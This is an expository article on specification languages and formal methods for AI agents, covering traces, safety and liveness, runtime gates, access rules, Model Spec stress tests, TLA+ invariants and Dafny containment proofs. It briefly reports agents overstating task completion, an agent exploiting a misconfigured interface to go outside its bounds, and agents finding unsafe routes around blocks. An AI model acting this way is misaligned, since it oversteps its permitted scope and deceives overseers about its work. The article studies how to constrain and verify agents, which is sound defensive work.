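# Specification languages for the behaviour of AI agents: what they must express and what formal methods supply

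## Agents, traces and specifications

A specification language is a notation for stating what a system may do and must do, precisely enough that a program can check the statement. Computer scientists have worked on such notations since the 1970s, at first mostly for programs that run several processes at once. The field is called formal methods, and it has only recently begun to cover AI agents. Developers write most agents' instructions in ordinary prose, which no program can check as it stands. Whether a common, checkable language could do better depends on what kinds of rules people need to state about agents and how much of the older mathematics still applies to language models.

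### What an agent is

An agent is a system in which a language model completes a task by choosing actions that tools carry out. A tool is outside software, such as a database, a payment service or a mail server. A tool call is one request to a tool, with a name and arguments. For example, `issue_refund(order, amount)` is a request for the payment service to send money. The tool returns a result, the model reads it and chooses the next call, and this repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide for developers, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a developer fixes the possible paths in code. A developer can therefore list a workflow's possible orders of steps before it runs, but not an agent's, because the model chooses the order during the run.

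The behaviour of a conventional program comes from its source code. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) argue that an agent's "program" is instead spread across prompts (the written instructions to the model), tool descriptions, memory, and the orchestration code that runs the agent's loop. A change to any of these can change what the agent does. For instance, a coding agent at Anthropic made mistakes with relative file paths after it left its starting directory. The mistakes stopped when engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths.

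An agent's components can also fail in combination even when each is sound on its own. In an example from Barke and Murali, an agent's prompt includes instructions to issue refunds, but none of its tools can report whether the returned item has arrived. An agent may also revise its memory, plans or instructions during a run, so it may later differ somewhat from the version the developer inspected.

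An agent's runs also differ even when nobody has changed anything. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of trials. Such an agent succeeds in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. An agent therefore corresponds to a set of possible runs, and a test samples a few of them.

### One run of a refund agent

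A trace is the ordered record of events in one run of an agent, and an event is anything the specification can refer to as having happened. *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking agents' plans and enforcing rules as they run, writes a trace as

$$\sigma = \langle (a_1, x_1, r_1), \ldots, (a_k, x_k, r_k) \rangle$$

where each entry holds a tool, the arguments of the call and the result. Barke and Murali give a short trace from a shop's refund agent, which is dealing with a refund of $127 on order 4821:

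| Step | Tool call | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order_details(4821)` | The call goes through |
| 2 | `check_return_policy(4821)` | The call goes through |
| 3 | `issue_refund(4821, 127)` | A gate blocks the call |
| 4 | `request_return_confirmation(4821)` | The agent follows a new plan |

After step 2, the record shows that the customer has authenticated, the order exists, and the return has the status "not_shipped". The shop requires the status "received" before it pays.

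A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether the trace breaks a rule. A gate is a monitor that can also stop an action before it takes effect. Here the gate compares the required status with the actual one and stops the refund. The agent then turns to the missing return.

### The specification, the agent and the enforcement

A specification states which behaviour is acceptable and is separate from the program that produces the behaviour. In the example, the shop's requirement about returns is part of the specification, the agent ought to meet it, and the gate enforces it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, made the same distinctions for computer security and gave a reason for keeping them. If a policy is defined as whatever some mechanism can enforce, then every policy is enforceable by definition, and there is nothing to learn by asking which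 ones are. Newer work does not always separate the parts this clearly. *Soteria* defines an agent as a model, a set of tools, an environment and a set of specifications, which is convenient notation but makes the specification part of the agent being judged against it.

An agent's specification and its instructions are often the same text. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes an example in τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The test inserts the company's policy word for word into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. It also scores the agent against that policy, giving zero reward for any violation, even if the customer got what they asked for. The policy determines which runs are acceptable, but including it in the prompt only makes acceptable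 runs more likely.

A run that *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces from the successor test, *τ²-Bench* (2025), shows how much room that leaves. A customer wanted $989.70 for a tablet refunded to a Mastercard. The policy permits a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, and the customer had paid by gift card. The agent had retrieved the order record, which included the payment method, but it still offered the Mastercard refund, and the customer accepted. In this system, a gate checks proposed changes to the database and, when it blocks one, returns the reasons to the model.

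An agent's claim that it has met a specification is poor evidence that it has. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) ran seven language models on the 87 tasks of the SkillsBench test. The agents claimed completion 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they passed the official checks. They followed between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions in the specifications, though that figure depends on another language model, which split the task texts into separate directions. The gap between claims and passes is the more worrying result, and measuring it does not require that step.

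Enforcement does not make an agent good at its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and treats specification, verification and enforcement as separate problems. It cites an experiment on τ-bench in which a mechanism blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study and the review recommends replication, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Whatever the figure, a specification that consists only of prohibitions is not enough, because a shop could satisfy it fully by switching the agent off.

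### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and define a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

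Write *S*\* for the finite sequences of states, *S*^ω for the infinite ones, and *σᵢ* for the first *i* states of a run *σ*. Then *P* is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

In words, every run that violates *P* does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo the violation. "No refund before the return arrives" is a rule of this kind. If the shop had no gate and step 3 had gone through, the first three steps would already violate the rule. Even if the agent reversed the payment at step 5 and the shop got its money back, the trace would still contain a refund before the return.

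*P* is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\; \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

so that any finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies the rule. "The agent eventually settles the claim" is an example. After step 4 the claim is still open, and nobody can call the rule broken, since the parcel may turn up tomorrow. The same would be true after four hundred steps.

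Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. "Refund the customer, but only after the return arrives" contains a safety part (no early refund) and a liveness part (a refund at some point). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *P̄* be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and let *L* contain every run except those in *P̄* that are not in *P*. The runs in both *P̄* and *L* are then exactly the runs in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because if some finite beginning had no continuation in *L*, all its continuations would be in *P̄* but not in *P*. Removing them from *P̄* would leave a smaller safety property that still contained *P*, which contradicts the choice of *P̄*.

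Schneider showed that a gate which only watches the steps of a run, and stops the run when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. This is because it must decide from what has already happened. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "nobody waits forever" into the safety property "nobody waits longer than a set maximum", since a long enough record can show the breach.

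If an agent's runs always end, one can check the complete trace to see whether a promised event occurred. Dantas and colleagues, for example, define plans as finite sequences and judge them as such. This works when the task ends with the run. But a refund claim often outlasts the conversation in which the customer made it, since the customer may post the parcel the following week. Counting every claim still open at the end of a session as a violation would be too strict.

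An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach, for example that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the price paid. Every invariant is a safety property.

Some rules apply to a set of traces taken together, and no single trace can satisfy or break them alone. These rules are called hyperproperties, and they are not properties in this sense. Suppose the law forbids a shop to let a customer's health influence its offers, and the agent offers a customer with an illness a $50 voucher. The trace of that conversation doesn't show whether the agent broke the rule, because that depends on what the agent would have offered if the file had not mentioned the illness. Schneider made this argument for information flow in general, since whether information passes from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values that the second variable takes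 in other possible runs.

### The three parts of a formal specification

Barke and Murali divide the formal specification of an agent into an abstract model of its runs, a logic whose formulas are true or false of that model, and a set of basic predicates and functions from the domain.

They propose a log of events as the model. It is easy to choose the wrong events to log. In their example, an agent may read an email and send a reply. If the log records only reading and sending, the agent can leak a password between the two and the trace will not show it. A subtler problem is that one run can yield several logs. For example, a rule may forbid acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. If an agent hands a resource it holds to a sub-agent (a second agent to which it delegates part of the task), the log may record the release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes.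 The run obeys the rule in the first log but breaks it in the second.

The refund trace has the same ambiguity. At step 3 the agent attempted a refund, but no money moved. A log of attempted calls would include this as a refund before the return, but a log of completed calls would omit it. So "no refund before the return arrives" is ambiguous until someone defines what counts as a refund event.

Barke and Murali are pragmatic about the choice of logic. English is enough to convey a rule, and someone who knows how to check the rule can write a program. A logic adds algorithms for deducing consequences, deciding whether a rule holds, and combining rules. The usual choice for traces is temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "once in the past". Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness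 of Multiprocess Programs*.

A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a state or an event, and larger rules are built from predicates. Some predicates, such as whether the amount is below $200, need only a lookup or a comparison, while others need interpretation. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent checks that the refund is at most $100 and uses a language model to grade whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration. A judge is a model that decides whether a predicate in natural language holds. Judges make such predicates easy to evaluate, but they have some rate of error, and any rule built from these predicates inherits the errors.

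### Seven rules for the refund agent

The following rules are inventions for teaching, and no shop has published them.

- R1: The agent refunds at most $500 per customer per day.
- R2: The agent issues no refund before the shop has received the return and the customer has confirmed.
- R3: Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, also when a sub-agent issues them.
- R4: The offer may not depend on a health note in the customer's file.
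- R5: No personal data goes to an unapproved address.
- R6: The agent asserts no order status it has not checked.
- R7: The agent eventually settles or escalates every valid claim.

Such requirements are realistic. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start, even if the customer gives a user ID without being asked. The agent must not make up information, and it must transfer the customer to a human if and only if the request is outside what the agent can do.

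Checking the rules against order 4821 takes very different amounts of information. Step 3 would have broken R2 in two ways if it had gone through, because the return had not arrived and the trace records no confirmation by the customer. R3 does not apply to a refund of $127. R1 does, but this trace is not enough to check it, because the same customer may have received $400 that morning in another conversation. Checking R5 and R6 requires the agent's messages as well as its tool calls. The order record would support "You have not sent the parcel yet" but not "your parcel is on its way", and a person or a model has to read the message to tell which it says. Checking R4 requires a second run with a different customer file. R7 is still open after step 4 and would remain open however many more reminders the agent sent the customer.

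## How agents are specified today and what is left out

Developers now specify an agent's behaviour in four places: the prompt, the model developer's behaviour document, a configuration file, and access rules on the tools. R2 and R7 are useful for comparing them because R2 forbids a refund before the return has arrived and the customer has confirmed, while R7 requires the agent to eventually settle or escalate every valid claim.

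### Prompts and instruction files

A prompt or an instruction file can state R2 and R7 in a sentence each. An instruction file is a text that developers keep with a project and that the system adds to the model's input when a run begins. In *A Survey on Agent Workflow*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 24 agent systems and found that most describe their workflows in prompts or lightweight data formats rather than in the formal workflow languages that businesses used before. The survey describes prompts as flexible and readable but hard to validate.

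During the run, usually only the model itself checks whether it is following the prompt. The wording can also be ambiguous. "Received" could mean that the parcel has reached the warehouse or that someone has opened it and found the right tablet inside, and the agent may interpret it differently from one run to the next. Even if the model understands R7, its run ends when the customer closes the chat, and the prompt does not start a new run next week to check whether the parcel came.

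### The behaviour documents of model developers

Companies that train models also publish documents about how those models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the structure of the best-known one. Its central part is a "chain of command", which assigns a level of authority to every policy and instruction so that the model can follow the higher one when two conflict. Developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. A larger set of defaults applies until someone with enough authority changes them. For unclear cases, the document provides worked examples and lists of considerations. To limit side effects, for instance, the model should prefer actions that are reversible, proportionate to the goal and unlikely to cause bad surprises, and balance these considerations against finishing the task quickly.

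The Model Spec is written for general use, so the developer who built the refund agent supplies R2 as an instruction. The spec's chain of command ranks that instruction above the customer's request, so a customer should not be able to talk the agent out of it. But the ranking doesn't settle what "received" means. The spec helps less with R7. OpenAI lists "tracking intent over time" among the skills on which trust in more autonomous systems will depend, but this is a skill it hopes the model will have, and it sets no rule about claims.

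OpenAI tests its models against the document with a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. A failed test does not always indicate a training error, because the company usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions.

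### Configuration formats

A configuration file describes what an agent is made of. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) presents a format from Oracle that lets developers define an agent once and run it in several frameworks, the software libraries for building agents. The file lists components such as the language model and the tools. For a fixed workflow, which the format calls a Flow, it also lists the steps, the control edges that give the possible next steps, and the data edges that carry the output of one step to the input of another.

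Programs can check such a file before anything runs, for example to confirm that every Flow has a start node and every Agent contains a language model. A separate test suite runs sample configurations in different frameworks and checks that they behave consistently.

A developer could build R2 into a Flow by adding a branch after the return check, so that only the status "received" leads to the refund step. The path would then enforce R2, but the file would not state it. If a colleague later added a shortcut that bypassed the branch, the file would still be well formed. If the developer instead gave the same tools to an Agent component, the model would choose the order of calls and R2 would go back into the prompt. For R7, a Flow can contain a loop that waits for the parcel, but checking the file's structure cannot establish that the loop ever ends. Agent Spec mostly describes the agent and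 specifies little about which behaviour would be acceptable.

Binard and Kljajević (2025), in *Prism*, come closer to behaviour. Prism is a small language in which a policy is an expression that selects an action. It has no "if". Instead, a true-or-false value is itself a function that picks one of two alternatives: true picks the first and false picks the second. Their thermostat policy lowers the heating above 23 °C, raises it below 20.5 °C and otherwise leaves it alone. In the same notation, R2 could read:

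```
refundStep := order |
  (and (returnReceived order) (customerConfirmed order))[Action]
    (issueRefund order)
    (requestReturn order)
```

This is short and precise, and a shop manager could probably learn to read it. But both tests check only the present state. Prism has no operator for "this happened earlier", so if the database doesn't store the customer's confirmation, someone has to write `customerConfirmed` in another language and have it search the record. Prism also can't express R7, because each expression selects one action and doesn't specify what a series of such choices leads to.

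The paper reports no experiment and leaves tools for automatic verification to future work. Such tools would help catch errors like the one in its policy for medical alerts, which compares heart rates using `gtTemp`, a temperature comparison that only the thermostat example declares.

### Access rules on tools

An access rule states which agent may call which tool, sometimes with limits on the arguments or a requirement that a person approve the call. Software outside the model enforces it, so the rule holds however the model interprets its instructions. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) gives an example from software development. An agent in "producer" mode can edit and test code but has no tool for merging it into the main version, while an agent in "reviewer" mode can merge but has no editing tool, so no agent can approve its own work.

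A plain list of permitted tools either includes `issue_refund` or omits it, so it treats the refund on order 4821 the same before and after the parcel arrives. The shop could require a manager to approve every refund, which satisfies R2 if the manager checks the return each time but gives up most of the benefit of having an agent. Rule languages such as AgentSpec go further and attach conditions to individual calls. None of these approaches helps with R7, because permitting an action doesn't require the agent to take it.

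Access rules also cover only the routes that someone thought to close. Prifti and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in which an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview model found its target broken and used a misconfigured interface to restart and inspect it from outside. They count this as a failure of instructions, since only the agent's own compliance kept it within bounds. It seems at least as much a failure of access rules, because a correctly configured interface would have rejected the request.

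### How many failures come from poor specification

The most cited figure is that specification issues accounted for 41.77% of failures in a study of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task among themselves. The figure comes from the spring 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports. The study examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and grouped 14 kinds of failure into specification issues, misalignment between agents, and problems in verifying the result.

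The October 2025 version is larger. It covers 1,642 traces, and a language model assigned the labels. The model's agreement with human annotators was a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first category is now called "system design issues", and its five kinds of failure add up to 44.2%.

Better specifications would not necessarily remove the full 44% of failures, because 11.8 percentage points come from agents that disobeyed the task specification. Clearer wording might have helped little in those cases, while a gate might have helped a lot. The category's new name is more accurate, since a flaw in a system's design need not be a flaw in any statement of what the system should do. The figures support the weaker claim that many failures begin in the part of the system that developers write rather than in the exchanges between agents. They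 also come from multi-agent systems of 2025, and a shop with one refund agent could see a quite different mix of failures.

### When models read the same rules differently

A more direct way to find faults in a text is to look for cases where its readers disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this for the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence", and had language models write user requests in which the paired values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

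Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. For each request *x*, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each of the two values. The disagreement among a set of models *M* is the larger of the two standard deviations:

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\left(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\right)$$

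where $r_i^v$ is the score of model *i* on value *v*. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

Each company trains its models towards different guidelines, so disagreement between companies' models is weak evidence about any one document. Comparing five OpenAI models that share the Model Spec is more informative. Three models from different companies, each given the full text of the Model Spec, judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the five models disagreed strongly with each other. When five different answers to one request all fail, it is reasonable to suspect a problem in the rules. Zhang and colleagues found outright conflicts in such cases. For example, the Model Spec requires models to assume the best about a user's intentions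 and also to avoid giving dangerous information. When the user may be a researcher, some requests have no answer that satisfies both requirements.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.42, and each pair gave the same verdict on roughly 70% of answers. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the answer explained a simplified version. One judge passed the answer as educational, while another failed it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. These three capable models often disagreed about whether a single chat message complied with a carefully edited text, so a shop shouldn't expect much better agreement about its own policy document.

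Zhang and colleagues built every request to force a conflict, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users run into one. The study also concerns chat answers, and tool calls may be easier to judge because they have names and arguments. Their objection that the Model Spec accepts both a bare refusal and a refusal with helpful alternatives is unconvincing. A specification has to separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable, and it can do that without ranking everything acceptable.

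### A specification language for software teams

Prifti and colleagues describe organisations whose teams direct agents with prompts, which nothing enforces, and govern people with workflow systems and review policies, which do not model agents. They claim that "no specification language exists for expressing these constraints as executable protocol". This is too strong for agents in general, because rule languages for tool calls exist, but it is fairer for whole processes in which people and agents hand work to each other.

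Their language describes a process as a set of modes, validators, constraints and a policy for disagreement. A validator examines a piece of work before or after the agent carries it out and returns "pass", "warn" or "blocker". The engine that runs the process then does one of the following:

- If enough validators pass the work, the engine issues a token, a signed credential that the agent cannot make for itself. Without a token the task does not run.
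- If there are too few passes but no blocker, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair the problem, and after that a person decides.
- If any validator returns a blocker, the work stops and a person decides, whatever the other validators returned.

The paper proves that no task can run without prior validation, assuming that agents cannot forge tokens, reach tools outside their mode, or act except through the engine. The proof does not show that the validators work well or that the constraints are consistent with each other.

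The authors' failure model shows how much depends on the validators. Suppose each of *K* validators misses a defect with probability *p*, and with probability *ρ* they all share a blind spot and succeed or fail together. The chance that all of them miss it is

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \rho p + (1-\rho)p^K$$

With the paper's illustrative values (*p* = 0.2, *K* = 3, *ρ* = 0.3), the chance that all three validators wrongly approve is about 6.6%, compared with 0.8% if they were fully independent. Validators that wrongly block also cause harm, because the others can't outvote them. In a simulation with five validators, one that always blocked stopped all good work.

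R2 fits this language well, because a validator could look up the return and the confirmation and produce a blocker if either is missing. R7 does not fit, because a blocked claim waits for a person and nothing in the language makes that person act. Prifti and colleagues leave the verification of temporal properties and goals to future work.

The main experiment tested whether the way an agent receives a working method matters. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. The working method was to make the smallest change that fixes the reported failure. Some agents got no method, some got it as prose in the prompt, and some worked under the engine. The engine's validator inspected each fix and sent it back if it was too sprawling, for up to four attempts. The agents ran on two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer,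 one cheap and one strong.

| Model and sample | Tasks | No method | Method as prose | Method run by the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, first sample | 94 | 59.6% | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Cheap, second sample | 96 | 49.0% | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| Strong, first sample | 98 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| Cheap, third sample | 191 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 67.0% |

Prose made no significant difference in any of the four runs. The paper summarises the engine's gain as 14 to 22 points, but that range mixes two baselines. The gain over agents with no method was between 9.5 and 22.4 points, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant.

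The result is good evidence for checking work and returning it with reasons, but not for the language itself. When Prifti and colleagues ran the same loop as an ordinary script, without tokens or an engine, agents solved 59.7% of the third sample, against 60.7% with the engine (p = 0.90). The agents in the loop also had up to four attempts, while the others had one, and no group had extra attempts without a validator. The experiment also did not test hard stops, because the engine ran in an advisory mode that never blocked anything. The researchers acknowledge this and reasonably explain that a benchmark without people counts a task that stops to wait for a human as a failure.

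The result on prose had one exception, a much weaker model, `gpt-oss:20b`. Prose raised its success rate from 9.1% to 19.2%, while the engine raised it only to 14.1%. The model could use the advice in the prose but mostly could not turn the engine's criticism into a working fix.

### Judgement and fixed rules

Some people think that this effort is misguided and that capable models need fewer rules, because a shop cannot foresee every case. If the courier confirms that it lost the returned parcel, for example, R2 forbids the refund forever because the return will never arrive, even though the shop clearly owes the customer the money. An agent that understands why the shop has R2 would see at once that the refund is due, but a gate that compares two status fields would still block it.

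OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective answers, such as mathematics, and doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. But it argues that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide every trade-off itself, and people would have nothing specific to debate or correct. OpenAI also expects ambiguity to cause more problems as agents become more capable and widespread. These are good arguments for writing rules down, but they do not show that a program must be able to check those rules.

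The case for checkable rules is stronger when a decision depends on whether an agent broke a rule. OpenAI expects dispositions such as "respecting scopes of autonomy" to matter more in autonomous systems. A developer might release a model only if it reliably stays within its authorised scope in internal tests. To score those tests, someone has to decide which actions fall outside the scope. If the refund agent searches a customer's older orders for signs of fraud, it stays within its list of permitted tools but arguably exceeds its task of refunding order 4821. Unless a definition settles such cases in advance, two testers could score the same run differently.

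Prose and checkable rules can also govern different parts of one agent's behaviour. The Model Spec already separates hard rules from defaults, though it writes both in prose, and Prifti and colleagues separate blockers from warnings. In the lost-parcel case, a gate can hold the refund while the model uses its judgement to explain the delay, attach the courier's confirmation and pass the claim to a manager. R7 allows this, since escalating a claim counts as dealing with it. The customer waits longer and the manager has one more case to read, which is probably acceptable for control over payments but would be far too much delay and work for control over every sentence the agent writes.

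## Invariants and why they do not suffice

A gate on payments needs a rule it can check against stored data, and the simplest such rules are invariants. R1, the limit of $500 in refunds per customer per day, is an invariant if the state includes how much each customer has already received that day. A component with access to every conversation, such as the payment service, has to keep this total.

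### The proof rule

To prove an invariant, it is enough to show that the condition is true at the start and that every possible step preserves it. The condition is then true after one step, therefore after two, and so on, so the proof does not require examining every possible run.

Let *p* be the total refunded to one customer today. At the start *p* = 0, which is within the limit. Suppose the payment service handles a request for an amount *a* in a single step. If *p* + *a* ≤ 500, it pays and adds *a* to *p*. Otherwise it refuses and leaves *p* unchanged. Either way, a total within the limit stays within it, so R1 always holds. If the customer has already received $450, the request for $127 on order 4821 would bring the total to $577, so the service refuses it. The proof does not depend on the agent's reasons for asking, so it holds even if the agent is confused or manipulated.

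The proof does depend on the words "in a single step". Suppose instead that two sub-agents each read the total, compare it with the limit themselves, and pay afterwards:

| Step | Action | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads $300 and finds that $150 more is within the limit | $300 |
| 2 | B reads $300 and finds the same | $300 |
| 3 | A pays $150 | $450 |
| 4 | B pays $150 | $600 |

Both sub-agents applied R1 correctly to the number they had read. The proof fails because paying is now a separate step that does not preserve the limit. The check and the update therefore have to be one step that nothing else can interrupt. The database may not show the breach, because if each sub-agent writes back the total it calculated, the record ends at $450 after $600 has left the shop's account.

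In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recalls learning in the 1970s how hard it was to write correct programs with several simultaneous processes. The processes' operations could interleave in so many orders that only a proof could establish that an algorithm worked. Developers who split a task among sub-agents face the same problem.

### Strengthening an invariant

Sometimes checking and paying cannot be one step, for instance because the bank takes several seconds to respond. The service can then set the money aside first and pay it out later. TLA+, a specification language that Lamport designed, describes such a system by its initial state and its permitted steps. A state gives every variable a value, and a prime marks the value after the step:

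```
Reserve(i, a) ==
  /\ hold[i] = 0
  /\ a > 0
  /\ paid + hold["A"] + hold["B"] + a <= 500
  /\ hold' = [hold EXCEPT ![i] = a]
  /\ UNCHANGED paid

Pay(i) ==
  /\ paid' = paid + hold[i]
  /\ hold' = [hold EXCEPT ![i] = 0]
```

`/\` means "and". `hold[i]` is the amount set aside for sub-agent *i*. Each `EXCEPT` line changes one sub-agent's entry and leaves the other unchanged. All amounts start at zero.

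R1 is now the condition `paid` ≤ 500. To prove that a condition *I* is an invariant, Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, looks for a formula *Inv* that satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1.\quad \mathit{Init} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}\\
&2.\quad \mathit{Inv} \wedge \mathit{Next} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}'\\
&3.\quad \mathit{Inv} \Rightarrow I
\end{aligned}
$$

*Init* describes the initial state and *Next* stands for any permitted step, here a `Reserve` or a `Pay`. A formula that meets conditions 1 and 2 is an inductive invariant. If it also meets condition 3, the rule that people care about holds too.

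R1 itself does not work as *Inv*. Consider a state in which `paid` is 450 and sub-agent A has 150 on hold. This state satisfies R1, but when A pays, `paid` rises to 600, which violates R1. *CIll* (2026), a method for generating invariants with language models, calls such a state a counterexample to induction. The system can never reach this state, because `Reserve` would have refused the hold. But "`paid` ≤ 500" does not rule it out, so the proof has to deal with it.

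The remedy is to prove the stronger claim that `paid` plus both holds is at most 500. `Reserve` preserves this because it checks that sum, and `Pay` preserves it because moving money from a hold to `paid` leaves the sum unchanged. For condition 3, the holds must also not be negative, since otherwise `paid` could exceed 500 while the sum did not. So *Inv* must also include `hold["A"]` ≥ 0 and `hold["B"]` ≥ 0, and to preserve these `Reserve` needs the line `a > 0`.

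That line is easy to forget. Without it, sub-agent A could reserve −$400. Sub-agent B could then reserve $900, because 0 − 400 + 900 = 500, and pay out the full $900. A tester might never think of a negative refund, but anyone who attempts the proof will have to consider it.

Lamport writes that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive as they stand, so proving them usually requires adding conditions. *A distributed resource allocation algorithm for many processes* (2012) reports that finding these conditions takes human intelligence even with a proof assistant. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024), which proves a property of a hardware protocol, describes how the work grows. Every permitted step must preserve each added condition, and a failed proof may call for another. If a condition turns out to exclude valid states, the researchers have to change it and redo the proofs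 that relied on it.

TLC, a program that checks TLA+ specifications, can test an ordinary invariant by visiting the states that a small model can reach. To test an inductive invariant, it must start from every state that satisfies the formula, including states the system never reaches. For one well-known algorithm with three processes, Lamport counted about 1.6 × 10¹³ such starting states, far too many for TLC to generate, although a laptop could check an ordinary invariant of the same model in about ten minutes. When he tried random samples of starting states instead, he found errors in three of his old specifications, whose invariants he had believed to be inductive. A shop's developers are likely to make similar errors.

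### A proof that holds for any model

The same proof rule can cover an agent's software as a whole. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies it to PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework that sits between the language model and the tools. The developer defines a graph of steps, and the framework moves from one to the next according to the action the current step returns. The verification uses Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that code meets conditions written alongside it.

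The Dafny code represents the language model as a method that returns a value of type `Action` but has no body, so nothing in the code describes how the model behaves. The verifier can use only the return type, so it must prove the conditions for every action the method could return. The proof therefore holds equally for a model that makes honest mistakes, one that attackers have manipulated, and one that tries to deceive its developers.

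The policy is a predicate Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state *s* before a step, the action *a* the model chose, the event *e* at the boundary between the framework and the outside world, and the state *s*′ after the step. When the framework rejects an action, *e* is an event with no effect. An invariant is the special case in which Π depends only on *s* and *s*′.

The proof works at two levels. An abstract machine describes safe behaviour at the boundary, and a more detailed machine describes what PocketFlow's dispatch loop does. Moon and Varshney show that the abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They also show that each step of the detailed machine matches an abstract step with the same action, and that whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, the detailed one does too. By induction over the steps, every trace of the detailed machine satisfies

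$$\forall i \ge 0:\; \Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

whatever actions *a₀*, *a₁*, … the model produces.

The policy for PocketFlow has three rules. The framework reads files only under a configured workspace folder, calls only tools on a permitted list, and takes no more than a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two sample workflows in four runs, and Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python.

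The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which Moon and Varshney state. The main one is "effect exclusivity", which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface. The proof would not cover effects that bypass this interface through a direct network connection or a bug in the operating system. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The code that turns the language model's raw output into an `Action` must also be correct, and users must trust the Dafny verifier and compiler. The formal model does not cover timing or concurrency.

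The result covers every possible model, which no amount of testing could do, but the three rules are weak. If the shop put `issue_refund` on the list of permitted tools, the proven policy would allow a refund of any amount. The method could handle R1, since amounts and totals are ordinary data, but the proof leaves out concurrency, which let the two sub-agents reach $600. A proof that the agent takes only permitted actions also rules out very little when the interface is wide, for example when one permitted action is "run any shell command".

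Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem but less clear for the deployed system, because more capable models are better at finding a route around the interface. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from bugs and bypasses of this sort.

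They also found a proof that succeeded because one safety rule restricted nothing. The template of safety rules had no field matching the data in one sample workflow. A language model that could see the source code left the template's field empty, so the rule about that field was true of every state. Similarly, "every recorded refund is at most $500" is true of a system that records no refunds. Dafny accepted the specification, as did three automatic checks the researchers had added to catch poor ones.

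### When there is no single state

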